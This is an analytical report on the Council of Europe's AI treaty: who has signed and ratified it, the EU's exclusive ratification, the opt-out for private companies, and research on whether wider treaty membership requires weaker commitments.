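The American pressure is on the public record, and the order of events makes it plausible that it influenced the AI Act, but that influence remains an allegation. There were also other reasons for the delay. Dozens of European chief executives had asked for a delay in July 2025, and the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late.

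The Act's difficulties continued into 2026. Schwab and colleagues cite the researcher Anton Leicht's view that its implementation has been delayed repeatedly and that enforcing it against the leading AI developers is politically fragile. In their September 2026 innovation statement, G20 ministers pledged to address market barriers and unfair trade policies, according to MLex.

### Southeast Asia's voluntary guide

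The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024. The guide is voluntary and mainly advises organisations on how to design and use AI responsibly. Unlike the AI Act, it does not ban any uses.

Technology companies and the EU both tried to influence ASEAN's AI guide. Reuters reported in October 2023 that ASEAN had sent a confidential draft to companies including Meta, IBM and Google for comment. Meanwhile, EU officials had toured Asian countries to persuade governments to adopt rules like the EU's. The final guide is much closer to what the companies wanted than to what the EU wanted.

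The draft ASEAN guide was already voluntary when the companies received it, and Reuters did not report what they asked for, so this does not show that they changed it. Singapore had published its own voluntary framework in 2019, and the ASEAN guide draws heavily on it. Okolo and Raji see ASEAN's work as a sign that regions are developing their own approaches to AI. Singapore had also taken part in the OECD's expert group and adhered to the OECD Principles, so some of the OECD's ideas may have reached ASEAN through one of its own members.

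## Do states that win concessions then join?

In January 2024, the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign an AI treaty that applied to private companies. The final text lets each state choose how to deal with companies, and all five signed it. None of the five had ratified it by late October 2026. The EU, which had wanted stricter coverage of companies than the final text requires, was the only party to ratify it by then.

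It is too early to call the AI Convention a failure. It has been open for signature for a little over two years, and the United States took almost five years to ratify the Budapest Convention on cybercrime after signing it. But time alone may not bring the missing ratifications, because the EU has barred its member states from ratifying separately and American policy has turned against international AI rules.

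### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories to the Council of Europe treaty in late October 2026. The latest was Albania, which signed on 15 June, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

| Group | Signed | Not signed |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, and ratified on 15 May 2026 | – |
| Council of Europe members outside the EU (19) | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia, Turkey |
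| Council of Europe members inside the EU (27) | None | All, because the EU joins on their behalf |
| Non-members that negotiated (11) | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Holy See, Mexico, Peru |

Argentina and Mexico both belong to the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, so distance from Strasbourg does not explain why six of the non-member states have not signed the AI treaty.

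The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe members. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, so four more signatories must ratify, at least three of them member states. If all four did so in December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027.

Some websites wrongly report much more progress than this. An August 2025 update to Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, said the treaty would enter into force that November, after ratifications by countries including the United Kingdom, France, Norway and Moldova. None of the four has ratified it, and France has not signed it. CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention* also mistakenly describes individual EU states as parties alongside the EU.

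### Why EU states cannot fill the gap

While the negotiators were arguing over companies, the EU's 27 states looked able to bring the treaty into force by themselves, but they have since given up that option. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), which approved the EU's ratification, reasons that joining the treaty could affect the EU's common rules because the treaty covers largely the same ground as the AI Act. EU law gives the Union the exclusive power to conclude a treaty in such cases, so the decision says that "only the Union should become a party".

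Since 2022 the Commission had leaned towards the view that the EU alone had the power to join the treaty, but not every government agreed. In August 2024, 24 governments voted for the EU to sign and three abstained, according to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2024). Portugal attached a statement arguing that the Union and its members shared the power to join. It noted that the treaty does not fully exempt national security, because states must still respect international law when they use AI for that purpose. The AI Act excludes such uses altogether, so in Portugal's view the EU did not have sole power over everything the treaty covers.

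The European Parliament approved the Council of Europe's AI treaty in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The EU ratified it two months later at a ministers' meeting in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

A French welfare office that uses AI still has to follow the treaty, because EU law requires member states to carry out agreements the EU has joined. But the EU, not France, will be responsible to the other parties for the office's compliance.

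The decision also rules out the states that might have ratified soonest. The first five to ratify the Budapest Convention, which had the same threshold for entry into force, were Albania, Croatia, Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania. All but Albania are now in the EU. The three Council of Europe members that the AI Convention needs must come from the 19 outside the EU.

### What Norway, Ukraine and the EU have promised on companies

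By October 2026, only three signatories had declared whether they would apply the treaty's main chapters to private companies or take "other appropriate measures", and their choices differed.

Norway declared when it signed that it would apply the main chapters to private actors. Its declaration is a single sentence with no qualifications.

The EU formally made the same choice, but with more conditions. It will apply the chapters to companies "through the implementation of" the AI Act, and mentions only companies that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available or use them there. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) says the Act covers the treaty's principles and obligations "to a large extent".

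Tenant screening software could fall into a gap between the AI Act and the treaty. A private landlord's system can determine whether someone finds a home, but renting is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses unless the software also scores the applicant's credit, so the Act's main duties may not apply. The treaty calls for remedies wherever a system significantly affects someone's human rights. The EU could answer that its data protection and discrimination laws protect the tenant, and its declaration allows for this argument by mentioning other EU law. Still, changes to the AI Act, such as the delay to the high-risk rules that the Commission proposed in November 2025, now also change how the EU carries out the treaty.

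Ukraine, a voting member of the Council of Europe, was the first state to choose "other appropriate measures", the lighter option that exists largely because of American pressure. It may not keep that choice, since it has applied to join the EU and would have to adopt the AI Act on entry.

The five governments that threatened not to sign have filed nothing. They can wait until they ratify, so they have not yet had to say publicly how they would use the choice they fought for.

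### Who could ratify next

Ten of the fifteen members that have signed have reasons apart from the treaty to adopt the AI Act's rules. Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Ukraine are formally candidates for EU membership. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway adopt much of the EU's market law through the European Economic Area. A state that has adopted the AI Act's rules has little more to do to comply with the treaty.

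Three ratifications from this group would meet the requirement for members, and the fourth could come from any signatory, including Uruguay. The treaty could therefore enter into force without ratification by any of the governments that demanded the compromise on companies. It would then cover very little of the world's AI industry outside the EU.

**The United Kingdom** has given no date for ratifying the convention. In February 2026, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked the government when it would ratify. The minister, Lord Leong, replied by listing the international bodies Britain works with, according to Hansard's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026). When Clement-Jones asked again in June, Baroness Lloyd of Effra answered that the convention was flexible and "does not create new human rights obligations", according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She added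 that states had broad discretion over how to carry it out, including through sector regulators.

A treaty that demands so little should be easy to ratify. The British government has to lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and can then ratify it unless MPs object. But an undemanding treaty also gives a government little reason to hurry, because a minister who believes that existing law complies has nothing to gain at home from using parliamentary time on it.

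British law may not comply with the treaty as easily as the minister suggested. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called the legal landscape for AI "patchy and confused". It found that no single body co-ordinates regulation and that some people harmed by AI will have no way to get redress. The treaty requires independent oversight, and effective remedies where a state's international obligations call for them. If Britain ratified it, the government would have to report to other countries on what it had done about both.

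Switzerland has the clearest plan to ratify. In February 2025 its government decided to ratify the treaty and change Swiss law where necessary, and it ordered a draft for public consultation by the end of 2026. Parliament will have to approve the result, and voters may be able to demand a referendum, so ratification is probably still some years away. Switzerland is legislating because of the treaty, which is unusual for a signatory that is neither in the EU nor preparing to adopt EU law.

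Canada and Japan both signed on 11 February 2025, and neither had ratified by October 2026. The Canadian government's policy is to put treaties before the House of Commons for 21 sitting days, but it does not need a vote in favour. Japan needs its parliament's approval. Neither country has a requirement comparable to the two-thirds Senate vote needed in the United States. Strict rules for legislative approval therefore cannot fully explain why governments that won concessions have not ratified.

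### The United States since 2025

The Biden administration signed the AI Convention two months before Donald Trump won back the presidency. The Trump administration began arguing against international AI rules almost at once. On the day Canada and Japan signed the treaty, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the summit's declaration.

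The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 criticised governance proposals from the UN, the OECD, the G7 and other bodies, saying that too many were burdensome, promoted values that America did not share or reflected Chinese influence. In September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

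The United States has also been leaving international organisations. On his first day back in office, Trump ordered withdrawal from the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement. Two weeks later he ordered a review of every treaty and intergovernmental organisation the country belonged to. In January 2026 he announced that the United States would leave 66 organisations, including the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. The list did not include the Council of Europe itself, where the United States is only an observer.

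The administration has still supported some international texts on AI. It endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026 and proposed the G20's Carolina Principles that September. Both are non-binding, and neither creates a body to monitor governments. The AI Convention is binding and has a Conference of the Parties, so even a lenient version is the kind of arrangement the administration says it opposes.

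#### What the signature still means

Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges a signatory not to defeat a treaty's purpose. This duty ends if the state makes clear that it does not intend to join. The United States never ratified the convention, but its governments have long accepted much of it as customary law.

American governments have disavowed treaty signatures before. In May 2002 the Bush administration wrote to the UN that it would not join the International Criminal Court and had no legal obligations from President Clinton's signature. The first Trump administration sent a similar letter about the Arms Trade Treaty in 2019. In October 2026 the treaty database still listed the American signature on the AI Convention and showed no such notice.

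The remaining duty is very light. Repealing Biden's executive order on AI, for example, would hardly defeat the purpose of a treaty that lets each state choose its own measures, and it is hard to think of an ordinary change in American AI policy that would.

#### What ratification would take

Even if the Senate approved the AI Convention by the required two-thirds, the president could still decline to ratify it. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, but the House of Representatives has no vote on treaties, and neither party holds close to 67 of the Senate's 100 seats. A Democratic Senate could hold hearings on the convention, but it cannot approve a treaty that the president has not submitted, and Trump's term runs until January 2029.

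The signature does not expire, so the United States could still ratify the treaty decades later, as it did with the Genocide Convention, which it signed in 1948 and ratified in 1988. Congress could make ratification easier in the meantime by passing its own AI laws, since American negotiators had refused to promise more than Congress had authorised.

A later president might try to avoid the Senate. In 2013 the Obama administration joined the Minamata Convention on mercury without a Senate vote, arguing that existing American law was enough to implement it. The AI Convention lets parties rely on existing measures, so a president could make a similar argument. Senators would probably contest it, and the next president could withdraw with about three months' notice. Hoxtell argues that the treaty's value depends on whether countries outside Europe ratify it. American ratification without a Senate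 vote would add one such country, though perhaps only briefly.

### Four older treaties

The United States stayed out of several earlier treaties despite winning concessions. The four in the table are well known partly because it stayed out, so they cannot show how often this happens. They also differ from the AI talks in an important way: the United States was a full participant with a vote in all four negotiations. They can still show whether giving it what it asked for was enough to make it join.

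| Treaty | What the United States asked for | What it got | Did it join? | How the treaty fared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law of the Sea (1982) | Looser rules on mining the deep seabed | Most of it, in a 1994 agreement that rewrote the mining rules | No; signed only the 1994 agreement | In force since 1994, about 170 parties |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Emissions trading, flexible targets and commitments from developing countries | Trading and flexibility, but no new limits for developing countries | No; signed in 1998 | In force since 2005, 192 parties |
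| International Criminal Court (1998) | Security Council control over cases; no trials of non-parties' citizens without their government's consent | A Security Council power to pause cases, and priority for national courts | No; signed in 2000, renounced in 2002 | In force since 2002, about 125 parties |
| Landmine ban (1997) | Exceptions for Korea and for some anti-tank systems, and a nine-year delay | None of its main demands | No; never signed | In force since 1999, about 160 parties |

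The United States won changes to the Law of the Sea Convention but has not joined it, which makes this the strongest case against the idea that concessions work. President Reagan refused to sign the 1982 text because its rules on seabed mining would have forced companies to share technology and limited how much they could produce. A 1994 agreement removed both rules. President Clinton sent the convention and the agreement to the Senate that year, and the Foreign Relations Committee backed them by large majorities in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate never voted on them. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, just enough to deny the convention the two-thirds majority it needed.

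But Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, which had also held back because of the mining rules, joined within a few years of those concessions. Judging the concessions only by whether the United States ratified would miss this.

In July 1997, five months before the final Kyoto negotiations, the US Senate warned other governments what it would not accept. It voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that set limits for rich countries without new commitments from developing ones in the same period. American negotiators won targets averaged over five years and emissions trading, which lets a country that emits more than its target allows buy permits from one that emits less. But they did not win the commitments from developing countries that the Senate had required. President Clinton never submitted the protocol to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

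The EU was wary of emissions trading at Kyoto but set up its own carbon market in 2005, which shows that a concession made to please an outsider can later suit the members.

The Rome conference that created the International Criminal Court also rejected the main US demand, which was to exempt citizens of states that stayed out. Governments did give the Security Council power to pause a case for twelve months at a time, and they let the court act only where national courts were unwilling or unable to. The United States voted against the text, but Clinton signed it on the last possible day, partly to keep some influence over how the court developed. The Bush administration's letter ended that attempt 16 months later, but the Security Council's power to pause cases is still in the treaty.

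The landmine negotiators refused to bargain over the ban itself. They did not need American consent because they could adopt the text by a two-thirds vote. The United States gave up on the talks in September 1997 but still moved some way towards the treaty on its own. President Obama limited American use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean Peninsula in 2014, President Trump lifted the restriction, and President Biden restored it in 2022. Five European parties that border Russia have since left the treaty, saying that they might need mines to defend themselves.

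The United States stayed out whether it got most, part or none of what it wanted. In the earlier example, a concession was worth making for members with no other law to rely on only if they believed the outsider was more than 60% likely to ratify. None of these cases suggests that negotiators could safely assume a likelihood that high, especially when the Senate had not said what it would accept.

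The United States ratified the cybercrime treaty, which helped its prosecutors get evidence from abroad, but the AI Convention offers much less in return for joining.

### A voice in the Conference of the Parties

A state that does not ratify has no seat in the Conference of the Parties, the body that will oversee the AI Convention. The Council of Europe says on its website that the Conference will determine how far parties are carrying out the treaty. It cannot punish them; its tools under the treaty text are consultation, public hearings, help in settling disputes and recommendations on interpretation.

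Those recommendations could matter a great deal because the text leaves so much open. The Conference can examine the effects of any party's declaration, including a choice to use "other appropriate measures" for companies. It also decides the format of the parties' regular reports, which must describe what a government has done about companies as well as public authorities. A voluntary code may look inadequate if the Conference asks for detailed evidence, but the lighter option will still require very little if a paragraph of general assurances is accepted. The United States had a large part in writing that option, but it will have no say in how strictly the parties interpret it unless it ratifies the treaty.

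The parties must agree on the Conference's rules by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force. The hardest issue will probably be votes. The EU is a single party but wants 27 votes, one for each of its member states. Under its decision of April 2026, the Commission should propose letting the member states join the treaty as well if the EU cannot get those votes.

The governments and the Commission describe this slightly differently. In August 2024 the Commission promised only to "consider other appropriate courses of action" if it failed to secure 27 votes, and defended its right to decide what to propose. France replied that a proposal to let member states join was of the utmost importance, and that it would otherwise consider "all appropriate steps".

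The number of votes could decide who controls the Conference, if its rules allow decisions by majority:

| Parties | EU's share with one vote | EU's share with 27 votes |
|---|---|---|
| The EU and four states | 1 of 5 (20%) | 27 of 31 (87%) |
| All 21 current signatories | 1 of 21 (5%) | 27 of 47 (57%) |

With 27 votes, the EU could win any simple-majority vote alone, even if every other current signatory ratified. Small states such as Iceland or Uruguay might reasonably ask why they should join a body in which they could never outvote it. But the rules must be adopted by consensus, so any state that is a party by then can block them. Canada or Japan could use this power if it ratified early, but the United States, as things stand, could not.

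A refusal might not change much in the end. If the 27 EU states joined separately, they would presumably bring 27 votes. The objecting state would have delayed the outcome and perhaps won a concession, such as a rule that important recommendations need more than a simple majority. The treaty does not say what happens if the parties miss the one-year deadline.

In its April 2026 decision, the EU instructed the Commission not to discuss national security or take a position on it in the Conference. If other parties want to define when a security agency's use of AI falls outside the exemption, the EU, the largest party, will not take part. The United States, which reportedly wanted the treaty to cover security uses, would have a chance to influence that definition if it were a member of the Conference.

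The United States could join late without an invitation, and once it ratified, it would have the same rights as the other parties. It would have missed the adoption of the first rules and any early recommendations, and could reopen them only with the other parties' support.

Governments outside a treaty can also keep some influence over it. In 2010 the United States attended a conference in Kampala on the International Criminal Court as an observer. The parties agreed there on how the court could try the crime of aggression and exempted the citizens of states that had not joined. American negotiators had failed to get a similar exemption for other crimes in 1998.

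In other cases, the outsider never uses the concession it won. The 1994 agreement on seabed mining reserved a seat on the governing council of the International Seabed Authority for the country with the world's largest economy, if it chose to take part. The United States has not ratified, so it has never been able to take the seat.

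## Does wider membership require weaker commitments?

Council of Europe members weakened the AI Convention partly to bring in states such as the United States, and by late October 2026 none of those states had ratified it. The concession looks large, and it may have been unnecessary. Political scientists have debated since the 1990s whether a treaty needs weaker commitments to attract more members, mostly using treaties on trade and pollution. The answer depends largely on whether every party must accept the same obligations.

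### One text for everyone

When all members must share one text, the most reluctant state that the others insist on including limits the depth of the commitments. Suppose four governments would accept depths of up to 10, 9, 7 and 4. A treaty among all four cannot exceed a depth of 4, but one that leaves out the fourth government can reach 7.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, used similar reasoning to argue that governments often comply with treaties because they have written them to require little more than they would have done anyway. Other researchers had found that states mostly comply even when there is little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues accepted that compliance was high but disputed that conclusion.

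*Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) quotes the example of the Mediterranean Plan against marine pollution. Governments reached consensus on the plan by removing any meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution then increased. Perfect compliance with the AI Convention could be just as uninformative if, as a British minister told Parliament, the convention creates no new human rights obligations.

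*Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan 2004) summarises a 1998 model in which the same three researchers treated treaty-making as a vote. Suppose eleven states differ in how willing they are to cut pollution. If all eleven join and choose one limit for everyone by simple majority, they get the limit that the sixth most willing state prefers. If only the five most willing join, they get the third state's preference, which is much stricter. The researchers therefore expected treaties that start with a few committed states and admit others later to become deeper than treaties that start large.

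### Gilligan's reply

Gilligan accepts that the trade-off exists when all members must adopt the same policy, but he points out that many treaties don't require this. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, set different emission limits for different countries.

He imagines three states around a polluted sea, two that want it clean and one that does not much care. Allowing the first two to pollute more would not win over the third, which wants its own factories to be free to pollute but does not want more waste from its neighbours. A treaty with tight limits for the first two and a loose limit for the third can leave all three better off.

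In Gilligan's numerical example, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty, and a fifth would emit 2. State 1 proposes the terms.

| | State 1 | States 2, 3 and 4 (each) | State 5 | Total pollution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Treaty without state 5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 2 | 3.47 |
| Treaty with all five | 0.51 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.18 |

Bringing in the reluctant fifth state leads three of the others to cut pollution more. They benefit from its reduction, so State 1, which proposes the treaty, can ask more of them and they will still sign. State 1 itself pollutes slightly more, but total pollution is over a third lower than under the smaller treaty.

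The result depends on Gilligan's assumption that if any invited state refuses, there is no treaty for the time being and the bargaining continues. He calls this a limitation. Without this assumption, State 5 could do even better by staying out while the others cleaned up.

Gilligan also excludes cases in which a single policy is the purpose of the agreement. Countries that share a currency have one money supply, and a customs union has one external tariff. When the European Community adopted its common tariff, some members had to raise their duties on frozen chicken to match it, and the United States retaliated in what became known as the Chicken War. The trade-off exists in such cases, and he notes that governments argued about leaving some states out of the monetary union at first.

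### How far the reply fits the AI Convention

The AI Convention combines both situations. Gilligan's reply fits its rules for private companies well, because each party chooses between applying the treaty's main chapters to them and taking other measures. Norway, for example, can apply the main chapters to its companies whatever Japan decides about its own.

The same chapters apply to every party's public authorities. If one government insists on softer wording about remedies because of its own agencies, the wording becomes softer for all parties. The old argument that wider membership requires weaker commitments therefore still applies to the part of the treaty with the firmest duties.

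Article 22 of the Council of Europe's text reduces the problem by allowing any party to give people more protection than the treaty requires. But members could have done that without a treaty, and higher standards at home do not give them a common standard to hold one another to.

Gilligan's stronger claim, that adding a reluctant state can make the others do more, probably does not apply to the AI Convention. In his model, states can trade commitments because each gains when another pollutes less. If a Canadian benefits office has to explain its automated decisions, people in France gain very little, so France has no new reason to tighten its own rules. His assumption of unanimity does not fit the Convention either, since five ratifications can bring it into force while everyone else stays out.

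He also assumes that every state wants the others to be as strict as possible. A state with large technology exporters may want the opposite, as American trade pressure on the EU's digital rules suggests. Letting other members keep strict rules for themselves would not satisfy such a state. In the treaty talks, however, the United States mainly wanted freedom to decide how to regulate its own companies, and letting each member choose its obligations could meet that demand.

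### What the treaty statistics show

Bernauer and colleagues tested the trade-off on 211 environmental treaties and protocols open to every country. They recorded whether each text had certain features, such as numerical targets or monitoring, and counted how many states had ratified it by 2006. They allowed for how long each treaty had been open and for the kind of problem it addressed. The percentages below compare treaties that have a feature with otherwise similar treaties that lack it.

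| Feature | Difference in ratifications | Statistically significant? | In the AI Convention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% | Yes | No |
| Monitoring | +6% | No | Yes, reports by each party |
| Enforcement | +6% | No | No penalties |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | Yes | Yes, by negotiation or other peaceful means |
| Assistance open to all parties | +79% | Yes | No, it encourages help only for states that have not joined |
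| Assistance for developing countries | +648% | Yes | No specific provision |
| A secretariat of its own | −34% | Yes | No, it uses the Council of Europe's |

Precise obligations seem to put states off, as the older argument predicts, but monitoring and enforcement do not. The largest difference is that treaties offering help to poorer countries have about seven and a half times as many ratifications. The main results held when Bernauer and colleagues looked separately at rich and poor countries, large and small ones, and democracies and autocracies.

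These results weaken the case for softening every part of a treaty to attract members. Negotiators who drop a precise duty may gain parties, but there is little sign that they also need to drop the reports and reviews. Governments that want more members from Africa or Latin America might do better to pay for training, although this would not do much to persuade the United States. The Council of Europe has made a small start with its HUDERIA Academy, which teaches a voluntary method for assessing AI risks. According to Hoxtell, the academy involved 30 countries in June 2025, but he was unsure whether its funding would continue.

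The study also has serious limits. It records only whether a treaty has a feature, so a weak monitoring clause counts the same as a demanding one. Bernauer and colleagues concede that most monitoring and enforcement clauses in their sample may have little effect in practice, which would explain why governments do not object to them. The sample also includes only treaties whose negotiations succeeded. The researchers think governments probably removed the most unpopular duties before agreeing on a text, in which case the ratification figures would understate how much such duties deter governments from joining.

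The count also gives every ratification equal weight. A treaty that gains ten small states and loses the United States looks like a success by this measure, although Council of Europe members cared a great deal about which outsiders joined.

Research on trade is more mixed. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that a group of states faces this trade-off in its first agreement, because the members of a large group want more varied things. They expect no trade-off in follow-up agreements. If AI treaties work the same way, the first treaty would be the hardest to make both broad and deep.

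What a treaty requires can also differ from what it changes in practice. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the GATT and the World Trade Organization, separates what members promise from how much membership increases trade between them, and measures the latter. The AI Convention has no equivalent of trade flows, so researchers would have to find out whether, for example, welfare agencies in member states changed how they use AI after ratification.

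### Five ways to let obligations differ

States could in principle avoid the single-text problem completely by having each pair sign its own deal. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, explain that one agreement for all offers every state the same terms, however burdensome it finds them, while tailored agreements multiply the work of negotiating. The 46 members and 11 non-members in the AI talks would have needed almost 1,600 separate agreements to cover every pair. The devices below instead keep one main treaty and adjust what each state owes under it.

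| Device | What it saves | What it costs | How states can abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice by declaration | States with different laws can join the same treaty | Parties owe one another different things | They declare vague measures, or switch to the lighter option later |
| Additional protocol | A disputed subject does not hold up the main treaty | Years of delay, usually with fewer parties | They send a subject to a protocol they do not intend to write |
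| Reservation | One conflicting law does not keep a state out | Gaps that vary from state to state | They reserve so much that little of the treaty remains |
| Federal clause | A central government does not promise what it cannot deliver | Gaps wherever local authorities do the work | They blame local powers for matters the centre could regulate |
| Starting small | Committed states can agree on a deep text | Little coverage at first, and latecomers had no say | Early members keep rivals out or demand favours for entry |

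Article 3 of the AI Convention lets each state declare whether it will apply the main chapters to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". This choice covers private companies only, and its value depends on a clear difference between the two options. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) finds them hard to tell apart. A state that applies the main chapters to companies still decides how to turn broad principles into national law. A state that takes other measures must still address the same risks, and may do so through voluntary measures. Norway's declaration may therefore promise less than it appears to, and Ukraine's may promise more.

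The AI Convention has no additional protocol yet, but its preamble allows for further instruments to supplement the treaty, and Article 23 lets the parties discuss them. A protocol could restore the right to human review for states that want it. It would bind only the states that joined it, whereas an amendment to the main text needs every party's acceptance. The likely drawback is low membership, since both cybercrime protocols have far fewer parties than their main treaty.

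When the United States joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a major human rights treaty, in 1992, it entered a reservation that kept its right to execute people for crimes they had committed as minors. Eleven European governments objected to American reservations, but the United States remained a party. The AI Convention is much stricter, because Article 34 bans all reservations except the one for federal states. This protects the text but could make American ratification harder. The Senate committee proposed six reservations to the Budapest Convention but could propose only one to the AI Convention, though it could still attach statements about how it understands the treaty.

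The one permitted reservation, the federal clause in Article 33, may prove quite broad because it lacks the Budapest Convention's ban on using it to exclude or substantially reduce a state's duties. The gap in coverage was small for cybercrime but could be wide for AI, since local authorities in the United States run most police forces and schools. The treaty would cover a federal agency's face recognition system but might not cover a city police department's.

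The AI Convention can start small only in its number of parties, since it needs just five ratifications to take effect. The reluctant states took part in negotiating the text, so the early parties do not get the stronger commitments that are supposed to justify starting small. Strengthening the treaty later would also be hard, because each new party gains a veto over amendments.

A treaty that starts with few members can still gain many more. Gilligan notes that the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer took effect in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which accounted for 82% of the world's consumption of the chemicals it limited. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, which presents a theoretical model, likewise finds that a group of signatories can begin small and grow large. Convention 108 is a less encouraging precedent, since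 it took more than thirty years to gain its first party from outside Europe.

The AI Convention also gives states flexibility that requires no declaration or reservation. They apply its principles in a way "appropriate" to their own legal systems, and must provide remedies only as far as their international obligations already require. A government can therefore accept weaker commitments without announcing it. Without a declaration to read, outsiders find it harder to work out what each party is obliged to do.

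### The example with a choice of obligations

In the earlier example, members had 20% of AI activity and wanted a depth of 10, while an outsider with 50% would accept only 4. With one text for everyone, lowering the depth to 4 lost the members 1.2 and gained them 2.0 if the outsider ratified, so it made sense only if the outsider was more than 60% likely to ratify.

If the treaty instead offers both depths, the outsider takes the weaker option, and so do members that account for a fraction *f* of the members' total activity. The loss is now 20% × *f* × 6, or 1.2*f*, and the possible gain is still 2.0. Conceding is worthwhile if the outsider's chance of ratifying exceeds 1.2*f* / 2.0, or 0.6*f*.

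If a quarter of the members' activity moves to the weaker option, the threshold falls to 15%. If no member weakens its own rules, the concession has no downside, so any chance of ratification makes it worthwhile.

Only members that would have accepted the strict text belong in *f*. Britain threatened not to sign a treaty that covered private companies, so it would probably not have joined under a strict text. If it now takes the lighter option, the treaty gains some coverage. In this calculation Britain counts the same as the United States, despite its vote. Ukraine is harder to place, because it chose the lighter option but might have joined without it.

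The formula also depends on the stricter option staying strict, but that option was weakened during the AI talks. Stoyanova traces how the drafts lost their references to an "AI subject", a person with specific rights such as access to records about a decision. These rights disappeared from the July 2023 draft, along with the explicit coverage of companies. A state that chooses the full chapters today accepts milder terms than those in the first draft.

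Suppose the depth of the stricter option falls from 10 to 8. Members that choose it lose two points, and members that choose the weaker option still lose six, so the threshold becomes 0.2 + 0.4 × *f*.

| Share of members' activity under the weaker option | Threshold if the strict option stays at 10 | Threshold if it falls to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20% |
| 25% | 15% | 30% |
| 50% | 30% | 40% |
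| All | 60% | 60% |

Letting states choose their obligations avoids weakening a treaty's commitments only if negotiators also protect the stricter option. Without that protection, EU states lose less than others because the AI Act still applies to them.

### Competition and copying

The share of members taking the weaker option may grow over time. A Norwegian company that sells hiring software might face costs that a competitor under lighter rules avoids, and it could press its government to change the declaration, which Article 3 allows at any time. If that share, *f*, rose from 25% to 75%, the threshold would rise from 15% to 45%, long after members had made the concession. The pressure is weaker where companies must follow the rules of the country in which they sell, because a foreign competitor selling in Norway would face the same costs.

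States that never join may also copy the treaty. In the example, 30% of AI activity belongs to neither the members nor the outsider. Suppose countries with a third of that activity, or 10% of the total, would have copied a strict text into their own law but copy the weaker option instead. Protection there falls from 1.0 to 0.4, which raises the threshold by 30 percentage points even if no member weakens its own rules. But some countries that would never have copied a strict text might copy a milder one, so the effect could go either way. About twice as many countries have drawn on the Budapest Convention as have joined it, which suggests that copying can matter at least as much as membership.

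Unequal commitments have a less measurable drawback in a human rights treaty. Governments can defend different pollution limits by pointing to differences in wealth or industry. It is harder to explain why someone rejected by a private employer's software should be able to contest the decision under one party's laws but not another's.

### The case for the compromise

Thomas Schneider, who chaired the negotiations, defended the result in a 2024 essay for Chatham House that compared AI to engines. No country has a single law for all engines. Each has rules for particular machines, their operators and their fuel, and these rules differ more between countries for road traffic than for air traffic. He thought AI would need a similar mixture, with more detailed rules under a shared framework.

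Schneider also argued that Europeans could not simply transfer their own system, with its human rights court in Strasbourg, to a global treaty. He wrote that more countries would be able and willing to accept a more flexible text. He added that all parties still have to address the risks from companies and report on what they do.

An earlier feasibility study, which Stoyanova describes, gave similar reasons for choosing a framework convention, a type of treaty that sets broad principles and that the Council of Europe seldom uses. According to the study, detailed duties might be premature for a new technology and could obstruct innovation, and states would be more willing to accept general ones. GPPi (2026), the research institute where Hoxtell works, likewise argues that a treaty about the effects of AI, rather than any particular technology, should adapt better and last longer.

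Courts can also give general wording more force later. Stoyanova argues that abstract duties are not necessarily weak, because the treaty requires AI activities to be consistent with human rights law. Courts could use the treaty's principles to develop that law, and the European Court of Human Rights already draws on other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets its own convention. This is much more likely to help someone in France than someone in Japan, which is outside that court's jurisdiction.

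### The case against it

Schneider had led the negotiation of the text he was defending, and the evidence only partly supports his central claim about flexibility. Bernauer and colleagues' results fit the claim for precise duties, but they give little reason to think that closer monitoring would have driven states away. Because the results concern treaties as a whole, they also cannot show that any particular concession led a particular state to join.

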